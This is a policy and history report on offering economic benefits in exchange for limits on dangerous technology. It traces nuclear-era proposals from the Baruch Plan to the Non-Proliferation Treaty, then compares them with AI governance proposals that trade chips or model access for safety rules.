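# Economic Benefits in Exchange for International Limits on Dangerous Technology: Nuclear Precedents and AI

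## What an exchange of benefits for limits is

A conditional exchange is an offer of benefits that start and continue only while the recipient keeps to an agreed limit on something dangerous. Statesmen and scientists have proposed such exchanges for nuclear technology since 1946, and researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI). The benefits have included money, reactors and fuel, and, in the AI proposals, chips and access to models. In 1950, for example, the American senator Brien McMahon wanted to trade worldwide economic aid for control of atomic energy. Whether such an exchange can last is a separate question from how far the nuclear experience applies to AI, which depends on the part of the exchange being compared.

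### The parts of the exchange

The offerer is the state, group of states or firm that provides the benefit, and the recipient is the state or firm that accepts the limit in return. The limit is the activity, material or capability that the recipient agrees to forgo or cap. Checking compliance requires both monitoring (gathering observations about what a party is doing) and verification (judging from those observations whether the party is keeping to the limit). The parties also need to agree on what happens after a breach, which in the simplest case is that the benefit stops.

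Political scientists usually call benefits offered in exchange for concessions carrots, inducements or positive sanctions. *The trouble with carrots* (Drezner 1999) sets three conditions for a carrot: it transfers a benefit relative to the status quo, it comes with a clear quid pro quo, and the concession in return is well defined. A benefit given in the general hope of gaining influence over the years therefore does not count. A conditional exchange meets all three conditions, and in addition the benefit continues over time and the recipient submits to checks.

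That rules out unconditional aid. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States paid to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. Drezner does not consider the plan a carrot, because Washington initially attached no demands to it.

Sanctions and export denial are harder to distinguish from a conditional exchange, because a promise to pay for compliance seems to contain a threat not to pay otherwise. The economist Thomas Schelling concluded that threats and promises were names for different aspects of one tactic. Baldwin's *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) argued that the difference depends on what the recipient expected when the offer was made. A reward leaves the recipient better off than it expected, and a punishment leaves it worse off. Withholding a payment therefore hurts only a recipient who was counting on it. For budgeting, a threat tends to cost its maker most when it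 fails, because only then must the maker carry it out, while a promise costs most when it succeeds, because the offerer must pay in every year that the exchange works.

The baseline can also change. In Baldwin's example, a man tips a boat and offers to stop if his companion will row. Similarly, a government might cut off another country's chips and later offer to restore them on conditions. The government sees this offer as a reward, but the other country may well see it as coercion. A benefit can also become part of the baseline over time. After ten years of deliveries, the recipient counts on them, so a warning that they will stop is now a threat.

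Buying an existing arsenal also differs from a conditional exchange. Drezner recounts that between 1992 and 1994 the United States used Nunn-Lugar funds, a budget for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, to persuade Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan to give up their nuclear stockpiles. Such a deal is mostly complete once the weapons are gone and the money has arrived. A conditional exchange restrains something the recipient could still start later, so the payments and checks have no natural end. Ordinary arms control involves no payment. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a class of missiles in return for the other doing the same.

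### Two test cases

Suppose a rich country has given its neighbour's hospitals $200 million a year for a decade, and everyone expects the payments to continue. It then announces that the money depends on the neighbour not building a plant that could make bomb material. This offers the neighbour nothing relative to Baldwin's baseline, because the neighbour already expected the money. If the donor would keep paying even if the neighbour built the plant, the money is still unconditional aid. If the donor would stop, the announcement is a threat to cut aid, which is a sanction. Only something added to the $200 million would count as a benefit offered in exchange.

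AI benefits raise the same difficulty, because markets may deliver them anyway, and an offerer cannot get much restraint in exchange for something the recipient will have next year without a deal. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, uses "benefit sharing" to mean deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's gains, with or without conditions. It points out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for advanced models are falling fast.

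Suppose a government lets a firm sell 10,000 advanced AI chips to a company abroad, at full price, provided the buyer does not resell them. The buyer pays, but it still receives a benefit if the government would otherwise have blocked the sale. An auditor with a list of serial numbers can check compliance. This is a conditional exchange if further shipments depend on the first chips staying where they are. A single shipment does not qualify, because the buyer receives the whole benefit on the first day and only threats remain to enforce the condition.

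Even the version that qualifies imposes a narrow limit, because its restrictions apply to the chips but don't stop the buyer from training a dangerous model on them. Nuclear agreements can be similarly narrow or much broader. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has item-specific agreements that cover only the listed materials and equipment, and comprehensive agreements that cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The IAEA's accounting, inspection and surveillance under these agreements are called safeguards.

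### Nuclear terms

Reactors and bombs both depend on fissile material, which contains isotopes (variants of an element) whose atoms split when neutrons of any energy, even slow ones, strike them. The two most important fissile isotopes are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium as low enriched below 20% uranium-235 and as high enriched at 20% or more. Typical power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapon-grade uranium is usually enriched to above 90%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation.

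Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 4%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238, and to get from there to 90%, only about 167 more. This calculation ignores the uranium-235 that a real plant loses in its waste, and counting atoms is only a rough guide to effort, but NTI's tutorial *Nuclear 101* also states that reaching 3–5% takes much more work than the remaining enrichment. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that over 90% of the work towards weapon-grade is complete at 60%, the level to which Iran began enriching in 2021. A stockpile of reactor fuel therefore shortens breakout time, which is how long a party needs to reach the forbidden capability once it decides to break the limit.

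Plutonium forms inside a reactor when an atom of uranium-238 captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with fission products, until reprocessing separates it from them. The same process can supply plutonium for a utility's new fuel or for a weapons programme's bombs.

Nuclear power and bomb programmes share mines, enrichment plants, reactors and much of their expertise. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which American officials and advisers drew up in 1946 as a plan for international control, described the two lines of development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Even enriching uranium to 90% does not prove a military purpose, since some research reactors use such fuel to make medical isotopes.

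### AI terms

Developers build and run AI models on specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), as of mid-2025 Nvidia dominated the design of advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's supply with machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

In a training run, a developer feeds data to a model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its output. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran at full speed for 100 days. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose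 models at a given date, which developers have generally made with the largest training runs.

A user can work remotely, without having the chips or the weights, by sending requests over the internet to a model in someone else's data centre or by renting time on the chips there. This matters for a conditional exchange because some forms of access are easier for an offerer to withdraw than others. A provider can shut off remote access at once. Chips in the recipient's own building keep working after a breach, although they age and replacements may stop coming. Nobody can reliably take back a copy of the weights.

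Like nuclear fission, AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and dangerous applications. A model that helps design a drug may also help someone design a pathogen. But AI has no agreed counterpart to the enrichment percentage, a single measurement an inspector can use to judge roughly how far a material is from use in a weapon. The closest equivalent is the total FLOP used in a training run, but it is a poor substitute because better algorithms yield more capability from the same compute.

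### The five premises

The case for a conditional exchange depends on five premises. The fifth refers to holders, meaning states or firms that have the dangerous technology or could soon build it without outside help.

- Price: the benefit is worth more to the recipient than what it forgoes, and costs the offerer less than the danger averted. What would a government accept in place of something it regards as vital to its security?
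- Separation: the benefit does not itself advance the forbidden activity. Can a reactor or a data centre serve its owner without bringing the bomb or the dangerous model closer?
- Verification: the offerer can see a breach in time to act, at a cost in secrets that the recipient will tolerate. What must inspectors look at, and what else would they learn while looking?
- Durability: both sides go on having reason to perform. What holds the recipient once it has the benefit, and the offerer once the danger seems to have passed?
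- Coverage: the exchange binds enough holders that outsiders do not undo the result. How many is enough?

All five conditions have to hold at once, at least roughly, but meeting one can make another harder to meet. Some recipients find advanced technology more tempting than cash, which helps with price but makes separation harder. Closer inspection helps verification, but it adds to what the recipient gives up, so the price rises.

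Scholars differ on what makes inducements difficult. Drezner mainly emphasizes verification and durability. States often cannot observe each other's actions directly, no court enforces their bargains, and goods and concessions rarely change hands at the same moment, so one side gets what it wants first and can then abandon the deal. He therefore expected inducements to be rare. According to a Tobin Project paper on carrots and sticks, economic promises fail, just as sanctions do, when compliance would threaten a government's security or its hold on power. That explanation fits one of Drezner's own examples, Pakistan's refusal of American aid in return for not testing nuclear weapons, at least as well as his does.

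Cortright (1997), in *The Price of Peace*, was more hopeful. He collected case studies, including North Korea and South Africa, and in some of them incentives worked where threats, sanctions or force had failed or were too dangerous to try. The volume also addresses the objection that such incentives are bribes or appeasement. Baldwin had noted how strongly this objection can affect decisions. When North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo*, offering to buy it back was unthinkable for President Johnson because national honour was at stake.

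### Why researchers compare AI with nuclear technology

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The usual reasons for the comparison are that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, can be used for good or harm, and confer strategic advantage. Researchers who fear a global catastrophe from AI also often make the comparison because they find no closer precedent for harm on that scale. Several of the works treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, because both are physical inputs that a few suppliers control. Hatz also notes differences. Chips emit no radiation that a detector could find, and the nuclear domain has no equivalent to the release of trained weights.

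Critics think the differences are more fundamental. Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, soon after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General had proposed an agency like the IAEA. The commentary in AI Frontiers argues more sharply that the nuclear regime is an export cartel, and that a cartel works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. On this view, plutonium and enriched uranium meet that test but AI has no such input, because smugglers move chips, rival manufacturers may catch up, and software can be copied at almost no cost. The commentary adds that a single crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually, though it allows that superintelligence might change that.

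This is the main caution about the analogy. It matters for a conditional exchange because the side making the offer needs something it can withhold. The caution counts most against offers of chips or model access. An offer of cash avoids the objection, because money can be withheld whatever happens to the chip market, but it still has to meet the other premises.

Hatz replies to critics that much of the literature does not need the two technologies to be alike. Researchers also use nuclear history for its vocabulary of deterrence and stability, for warnings about what fails, and as proof that governments have seriously discussed radical proposals. This is a fair defence of the literature, but it helps less with a proposal to apply a nuclear bargain to AI, where the differences between the technologies matter fully. A historian's correction in Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*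 may be more useful here. Röhrlich disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, came with a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She writes that most proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where the line lay, and that governments had to negotiate it.

The nuclear record is probably a better guide to some of the premises than to others. Governments may weigh income against security, and behave after the first payments arrive, in much the same way whether the limit concerns uranium or chips. But inspectors' ability to detect violations and the chance of keeping a benefit separate from the danger both depend on the technology, so those premises need evidence specific to AI.

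## Nuclear-era offers, 1946 to 1968

The United States, then the only country with the bomb, produced the first plan for such an exchange. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how governments could control atomic energy. The committee passed the detailed work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Byrnes published their findings in March.

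### International ownership and the Baruch Plan

The Acheson–Lilienthal report first considered the simplest scheme, in which countries keep their own plants, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. It rejected this scheme, mostly for practical reasons. One diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments, and recognise methods nobody had told them about. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want a career of auditing and suspicion, and they expected host countries to resent foreigners with access to industrial secrets.

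The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could yield bomb material. Countries would keep the "safe" activities, under licence from the Authority. This would make inspection easier, because any enrichment plant the Authority did not own would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge whether a country was misusing a legal one. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country could gain much of an advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

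President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It followed the report closely. According to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would promote peaceful uses, license research reactors, lease out fuel and let countries produce some power. The United States would share its knowledge in stages. Once an adequate control system was working, it would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. In return, every country would give up the right to build a bomb or run a dangerous plant of its own. The offer was open to all countries, but the Soviet Union's answer mattered most.

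The peaceful benefit was further off than Baruch's speech suggested. *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme, mentions commentators who thought industrial nuclear power was still a decade or two away. The benefit also carried some of the danger. Baruch estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants.

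Because of that estimate, Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violations, a subject on which the consultants had proposed nothing. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if none of its five permanent members objected, so the Soviet Union could block action against itself. Baruch wanted the five to give up this veto for atomic violations alone. American officials argued in July that the Council's members would lose nothing else, because they would already have agreed unanimously to outlaw the weapon. Moscow had reason to think it would lose more, since without a veto, a majority that usually sided with Washington would have decided whether the Soviet Union had cheated and what to do about it. The General Assembly endorsed the plan in 1948 by 40 votes to 6.

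The two governments also disagreed about who would go first. The plan had separate stages for a worldwide survey of uranium deposits, the Authority's takeover of atomic plants, and the disposal of fissile material. Acheson's committee had noted that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The Soviet Union might therefore have opened its territory to surveyors while the American stockpile was still growing. Under the Soviet counter-proposal of 19 June, the United States would instead destroy its bombs first and negotiate about control afterwards. Under either proposal, the side that acted first would have had little leverage left to hold the other to its promise, a problem Drezner describes for inducements in general.

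According to the Joint Committee, Soviet negotiators changed some of their positions over the next two years. In June 1947 they accepted periodic inspection, though normally only of plants that a government had declared. In September 1948 they dropped their demand that prohibition come before control and proposed that both take effect at the same time. The majority replied that nobody could build a control system overnight. The Soviet negotiators did not change their position on ownership or the veto. The majority's plan had become very detailed. It allowed the agency to make spot aerial surveys of up to 5% of a country's territory every two years, or 2,000 square miles if that was larger, and required a warrant for some searches of private property.

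By May 1948 the UN commission had reported an impasse. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device, which ended the monopoly the United States had been offering to give up. The last consultations stopped on 19 January 1950, when the Soviet delegates walked out over who should represent China.

The Joint Committee's staff blamed the failure on Moscow, which they said put its sovereignty ahead of world security. Their view has some merit, since a system that inspects only declared plants cannot find a secret one. But the staff worked for an American committee, and their account gives little weight to what the Soviet Union would have given up. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a later study for Congress, is more critical of the American negotiators, who it says relied too heavily on a technical scheme and paid little attention to Soviet requirements.

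Wu also describes two domestic developments that made the American offer less convincing. The army discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, and as its conventional forces weakened, the country relied more on the bomb. That summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade the exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that enforceable safeguards existed. Although the act gave precedence to any future international agreement, a foreign government could reasonably wonder whether Congress would ever release the benefit Baruch was promising.

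The Baruch Plan is hard to treat as a fair test of whether economic benefits can persuade a state to accept limits. The Soviet Union would have had to immediately stop its own bomb programme, admit foreign inspectors and give up its veto, in exchange for nuclear energy that was still distant and that nobody had put a value on. The plan mainly offered security, through an American promise to disarm later that the Soviet government did not trust.

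### Szilard's tenth of national income

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American bomb project in 1939, thought the incentive had to be much larger and reach ordinary people. In March 1947 he proposed that each nation contribute 10% of its national income to building a world community. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *A Scientist's Peace Formula* (1947), the American share would be $15 billion a year. The money would pay to ship American farm products to needy countries, build a large consumer-goods industry in Russia and elsewhere, and soften the effects of American depressions abroad. Under the plan's cultural programme, a fifth of the students at American universities would eventually come from abroad, and the editors of *Pravda* and the *New York Times* would each edit a daily page in the other's paper.

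Szilard put the chance of establishing permanent peace at about one in ten and offered the plan as a way to make the most of it. He acknowledged that he was asking a lot of Americans, who would put as much into peace as into defence for an intangible return.

As the *Chronicle* reported it, the plan offered a very large benefit but did not require countries to give up any particular activity or accept inspection in return. Szilard wanted to show people, "especially the Russians", that cooperation was their only hope, and he expected restraint to follow. By the definition used earlier, the plan is closer to aid given in the hope of influence than to a conditional exchange. The Soviet Union would also have had to contribute a tenth of its own income, so it is unclear how much it would have gained on balance.

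No government adopted the idea, and Szilard had no authority to offer it to anyone. His lack of authority became a problem later in the year, when he wrote an open letter urging Stalin to make the first move. He suggested that Stalin broadcast to the American people every month, describe a complete postwar settlement, and invite the American president to address Russians in the same way. To meet the objection that a generous opening offer weakens a negotiator, Szilard said Stalin could present the offer as a whole and ask for a change in his favour for every change Washington wanted in its own.

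Szilard would have preferred to send the letter privately. The Logan Act of 1799 restricts private dealings with foreign governments, so he asked the attorney general for permission. He reports in *To Stalin* that he did not get it, and he published the letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* instead.

### McMahon's $50 billion

Three years later the idea of paying for peace found a much more powerful sponsor in Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and had given his name to the 1946 act. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, and McMahon responded in the Senate on 2 February.

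The Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950) summarises the speech in which McMahon said the United States had two choices. It could wage the Cold War indefinitely and hope that pressure would reform Russia, while taxes rose and freedoms shrank, or it could make an all-out effort to stop the arms race. He preferred the second because he read history as showing that arms races end in war. He wanted to reach the Russian people through leaflets and a stronger Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcasting service. He also called for a UN meeting in Moscow.

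The speech's central proposal was that the United States set aside two-thirds of its arms spending for five years, $50 billion in all. The United Nations would administer the fund, and other countries would add similar contributions. The fund would pay for Truman's Point IV programme of technical help for poorer countries, the development of peaceful atomic energy everywhere, and general economic aid to all countries, including the Soviet Union.

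The *Spectator*, a British weekly, reported two conditions: an effective and generally accepted plan for controlling atomic energy, and agreement by every country to turn two-thirds of its own arms spending to constructive ends. The Federation's summary mentions the other countries' contributions without calling them a condition. On the *Spectator*'s account, this was a conditional exchange with a broad limit, since it covered conventional as well as atomic arms.

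The figures imply that the United States was spending about $15 billion a year on arms and would have kept $5 billion of it. The Marshall Plan cost roughly $13 billion over about four years, so McMahon's fund would have been nearly four times as large in total and about three times as large per year. Szilard's figures imply a US national income of about $150 billion, so $10 billion a year would have been nearly 7% of it. That income figure is too low for 1950, when official statistics put gross domestic product (GDP), a somewhat broader measure, at close to $300 billion. The fund would have taken a little over 3% of GDP each year.

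In principle, none of this required new taxes, because the money came out of the arms budget. But the United States risked its security. If the Soviet Union secretly kept up its arms spending, the United States would have cut its own forces by two-thirds and helped to pay for Soviet recovery as well. Such cheating would have been hard to detect, because outsiders had little way to verify the military budget of a closed state, whereas an inspector can visit a reactor.

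McMahon's staff had reason to think the time was right for at least part of the limit. The Joint Committee's study noted that nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb, and suggested that preventing a weapon from being made might be easier than eliminating it later, because no government would yet have a stockpile to hide. The study also raised the question of whether inspection alone might be enough for tritium, a form of hydrogen that such bombs were expected to use. Unlike uranium and plutonium, tritium had no known peaceful use outside the laboratory, so a ban on producing it in quantity would have had almost no effect on civilian industry.

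### The replies to McMahon

The administration replied within a week. On 8 February Acheson, by then secretary of state, told reporters that agreements with the Soviet government were useful only when they recorded existing facts. American policy, he said, was therefore to create strength wherever the non-Soviet world was weak and let agreement follow, though he warned that the path would be long and difficult. The next day Truman said that there was no use in getting "all steamed up", that no new approach to the Soviet Union was needed, and that the Baruch Plan was as good as on the day it was drawn up.

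Acheson's position was a serious objection to exchanges in general. If the Soviet government would keep only agreements that matched the balance of power, a payment would gain the United States nothing that its strength would not secure anyway. His argument is weaker against a fund that pays out in yearly instalments, because Washington could have stopped paying as soon as it detected a breach. That safeguard would still have depended on Washington's ability to detect breaches.

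Senator Millard Tydings, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, argued in the Senate on 6 February that atomic inspection was futile without complete disarmament. If a conventional war broke out when neither side had atomic bombs, he said, the inspectors would have to leave and both sides would race to build them. Tydings wanted a world conference to bring about general disarmament within four years. But like McMahon, he thought Russia would rather spend its resources on raising living standards than on hydrogen bombs if it could safely do without them.

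Senator Henry Cabot Lodge said that an immediate offer of two-power talks would look like weakness to Russia and disrupt collective security in the West (Stars and Stripes, 1950). McMahon thought that the West could gain even from a refusal. On 1 March, he proposed that the Western powers draft a peace programme and then call the UN meeting in Moscow (Past Daily, 2018). If the Soviet government declined, "all the world would know the meaning of their refusal". This was a sensible way to win over Western opinion, but it may also have given Moscow reason to suspect that the offer was propaganda.

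The British government would not take up the plan either. On 15 March Tom Driberg, a Labour member of Parliament, asked the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, what he had heard from Washington about it and whether he would start a discussion of it. According to Hansard, Bevin answered that the American government had sent him nothing. He thought it improper to raise a proposal that would cost American taxpayers so much when their own government had not made it.

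The United States never offered McMahon's proposal to Moscow, so the proposal is not evidence that Moscow would have refused. The *Spectator* mentioned a vague report that the Soviet government was willing to meet American representatives at any time, but nobody used such a meeting to ask about the $50 billion.

It is still doubtful that the money would have been enough. The first condition was an accepted plan for atomic control, and the Soviet Union had spent more than three years rejecting the only detailed plan under discussion. In 1947 it had also turned down a place in the Marshall Plan, partly because participants had to disclose information about their economies. But a UN-administered fund might have been easier to accept than an American one, and nobody had ever offered Moscow this much to open its plants to inspectors. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American arms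 spending rose steeply, eliminating the savings McMahon had meant to use.

### Eisenhower's aid fund and uranium bank

Dwight Eisenhower made two official offers in 1953, his first year as president, and only the second produced results. On 16 April, the month after Stalin's death, he told a meeting of newspaper editors that the United States would ask its people to put a substantial percentage of any savings from real disarmament into a fund for world aid and reconstruction. He wanted broad limits, including ceilings on armed forces, a cap on the share of strategic materials going to military use, and international control of atomic energy, with UN inspection to enforce them. He also asked the new Soviet leaders for early signs of good faith, such as an armistice in Korea and a treaty restoring Austria's independence.

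Eisenhower's offer resembled McMahon's plan, but it named no sum or percentage, so a Soviet planner could not have worked out what it was worth. The fund would have stayed empty until disarmament produced savings, which protected the United States but meant that the recipient had to disarm first. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full along with a critical reply. The two sides did not agree on any disarmament, so there were no savings to share.

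The second offer required much less. On 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower proposed that the governments principally involved, including the Soviet government, contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and make it available for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. He said a great virtue of the plan was that it could begin without a worldwide inspection system, the issue on which the earlier talks had broken down.

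The limit on the great powers was correspondingly slight, since each would lose only the material it deposited and could go on making bombs with the rest. Even this limit favoured the United States, which had the larger stockpile. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days later that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

The Soviet government at first insisted that a ban on nuclear weapons come before any such pool. It also objected that power reactors would produce bomb material, a concern later critics of Atoms for Peace have shared. It still joined the negotiations to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. A conference of 81 countries approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and the statute came into force in July 1957. Congress had by then relaxed the secrecy rules of the 1946 act so that American firms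 and laboratories could help other countries build reactors.

The agency that emerged supplied little material as a bank, because suppliers generally preferred to deal with their customers directly. But its statute does set out a detailed conditional exchange. A country that receives the agency's help promises not to use it for any military purpose and admits inspectors to check. If the country breaks the promise, the agency's board can cut off the help, demand the return of materials and equipment, and report the matter to the Security Council.

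The exchange was also narrow, because safeguards applied only to the specific items covered by each agreement. A country could accept a reactor on these terms and use its own uranium to work on a bomb elsewhere without breaking its agreement with the agency. Governments could join without settling the question on which the Baruch Plan had failed, because the statute did not restrict their military programmes.

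### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 treaty extended the limit from particular reactors to bombs themselves, but only for countries that did not already have them. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition, and every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

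In Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive. Article III requires them to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards. It also bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.

The next two articles set out the benefits. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as a state uses it in keeping with its promise not to build weapons. Members also agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular regard for developing countries. Article V provides for access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a charge that excludes research and development costs. Some engineers then hoped to use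 such explosions to dig canals and harbours. In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

States without nuclear weapons had to bargain for some of these benefits. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The drafts left the safeguards article blank because the two countries had not yet agreed on it, and they had no article on disarmament. The states without nuclear weapons pressed for firmer promises on technology and disarmament, and later drafts included them.

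The treaty defines some obligations more precisely than others. A non-nuclear state must begin negotiating its safeguards agreement within a fixed period, and an inspector can report that some of its uranium is missing. But nobody can measure whether a supplier has facilitated the "fullest possible" exchange, and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The treaty also sets no penalty for breach, and a member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

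The condition itself also had a weakness, since Article III required safeguards on whatever a supplier exported but did not require the buyer to join the treaty. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy a reactor by accepting inspection of that reactor alone, while remaining free to build a bomb.

Sixty-two states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on the first day, 1 July 1968. It came into force in March 1970. France and China did not join until 1992.

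### What the adopted offers had in common

The offers that governments adopted required little from the two strongest powers. The Baruch Plan, McMahon's fund and the proposals in Eisenhower's April speech would all have limited the American and Soviet arsenals and opened both countries to inspection. The enforceable limits in the IAEA statute and the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty applied to other countries. The statute let both powers keep all their bombs, and in the treaty they promised only to negotiate on disarmament.

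Those limits were significant, because the treaty eventually bound countries such as Sweden and West Germany, which had the industry and the scientists to build a bomb. But these countries were giving up a weapon they did not yet have, which fits the Joint Committee's suggestion that never building something is easier than dismantling it. They could also hope that their neighbours would accept the same limit, and some governments may have valued that more than any reactor.

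The adopted offers were also easier to start. The agency could open with a small budget and a few projects, and a country could sign the treaty before negotiating the details of inspection. Baruch's Authority could not start until the Soviet Union agreed to international ownership, inspection and the loss of its veto.

The size of the benefit does not reliably predict whether an offer succeeded. The two largest sums, Szilard's and McMahon's, came to nothing, but no government ever offered either sum, so their failure is not evidence that money is ineffective. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most of the world joined, attached no amount of money to its promises. Official backing was clearly necessary but not sufficient, since the Baruch Plan and the April speech both had it and failed.

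The changed relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union may explain as much as the terms of the offers do. In 1946 each government saw the other as the danger a control system had to contain. By 1967 both had large arsenals and shared an interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, so they could work together to draft the treaty's limits on those countries.

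## Proposals to exchange AI benefits for limits on AI

Researchers who propose such exchanges for AI have borrowed mainly from the nuclear offers that governments adopted, Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In most of their schemes, the leading state continues developing AI under safety rules, and other states get access to the technology itself, as chips or models, if they accept similar rules. One draft agreement from 2025 would stop the leading states as well.

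### Chips in return for safety rules

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states that make three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI domestically, under common standards aimed at catastrophic risks. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would also try to keep high-risk systems away from non-members, through export controls on chips and cloud computing and security rules that make model weights harder to steal.

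The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, while the controls stop outsiders from undercutting them. The scheme has leverage because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

The limit is milder than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, and O'Keefe expects that basic safeguards and ordinary law enforcement would often make it acceptable to deploy models that have them. So in most cases members could go on developing frontier AI, but no longer on their own terms.

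An intergovernmental organisation would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Instead, the organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would assess one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. He concedes that this works best if private firms do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government may be lenient with a firm it considers a national champion, and would probably be even more lenient with its own project.

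Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar exchange. Within each country, a firm could acquire enough advanced chips for a frontier training run only if it accepted government oversight. An International AI Agency would set standards for these national systems and check that countries met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the states that make advanced chips would not export large quantities of them to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that later complied could start buying again.

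Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but his condition covers more than the goods sold. To buy chips under his agreement, a country would need acceptable oversight of all its frontier training runs, including those on chips it already had.

The agreement would leave most of the computer industry alone. Belfield and his co-authors estimate in an earlier paper that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield also argues that a cut-off would hurt, because chips are soon out of date and a developer who cannot buy the next generation falls behind. This is persuasive for a country that wants to compete at the frontier, but one content to run its existing models would feel the penalty much later.

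Belfield raises three objections himself. Controls encourage smuggling and rival chip industries. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a rule that allows some states to have the technology but not others, as many countries resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China might also see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies to this last objection that American controls already denied China advanced chips altogether, so an agreement would at least give it a way to get them. That was a reasonable answer in 2024, though it depended on the controls staying in place.

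Some proposals offer states a share in a joint project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several that would allow only a single international laboratory to develop AI using more than a certain amount of training compute. In one proposal, this laboratory is called the Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 and would presumably face the same difficulty, since the states with the most to give up would have to hand over their best projects at the start.

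Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal is a "conditional" treaty under which a network of government institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. The condition concerns safety, so they use "conditional" in a different sense from this report.

### Market access and tailored offers

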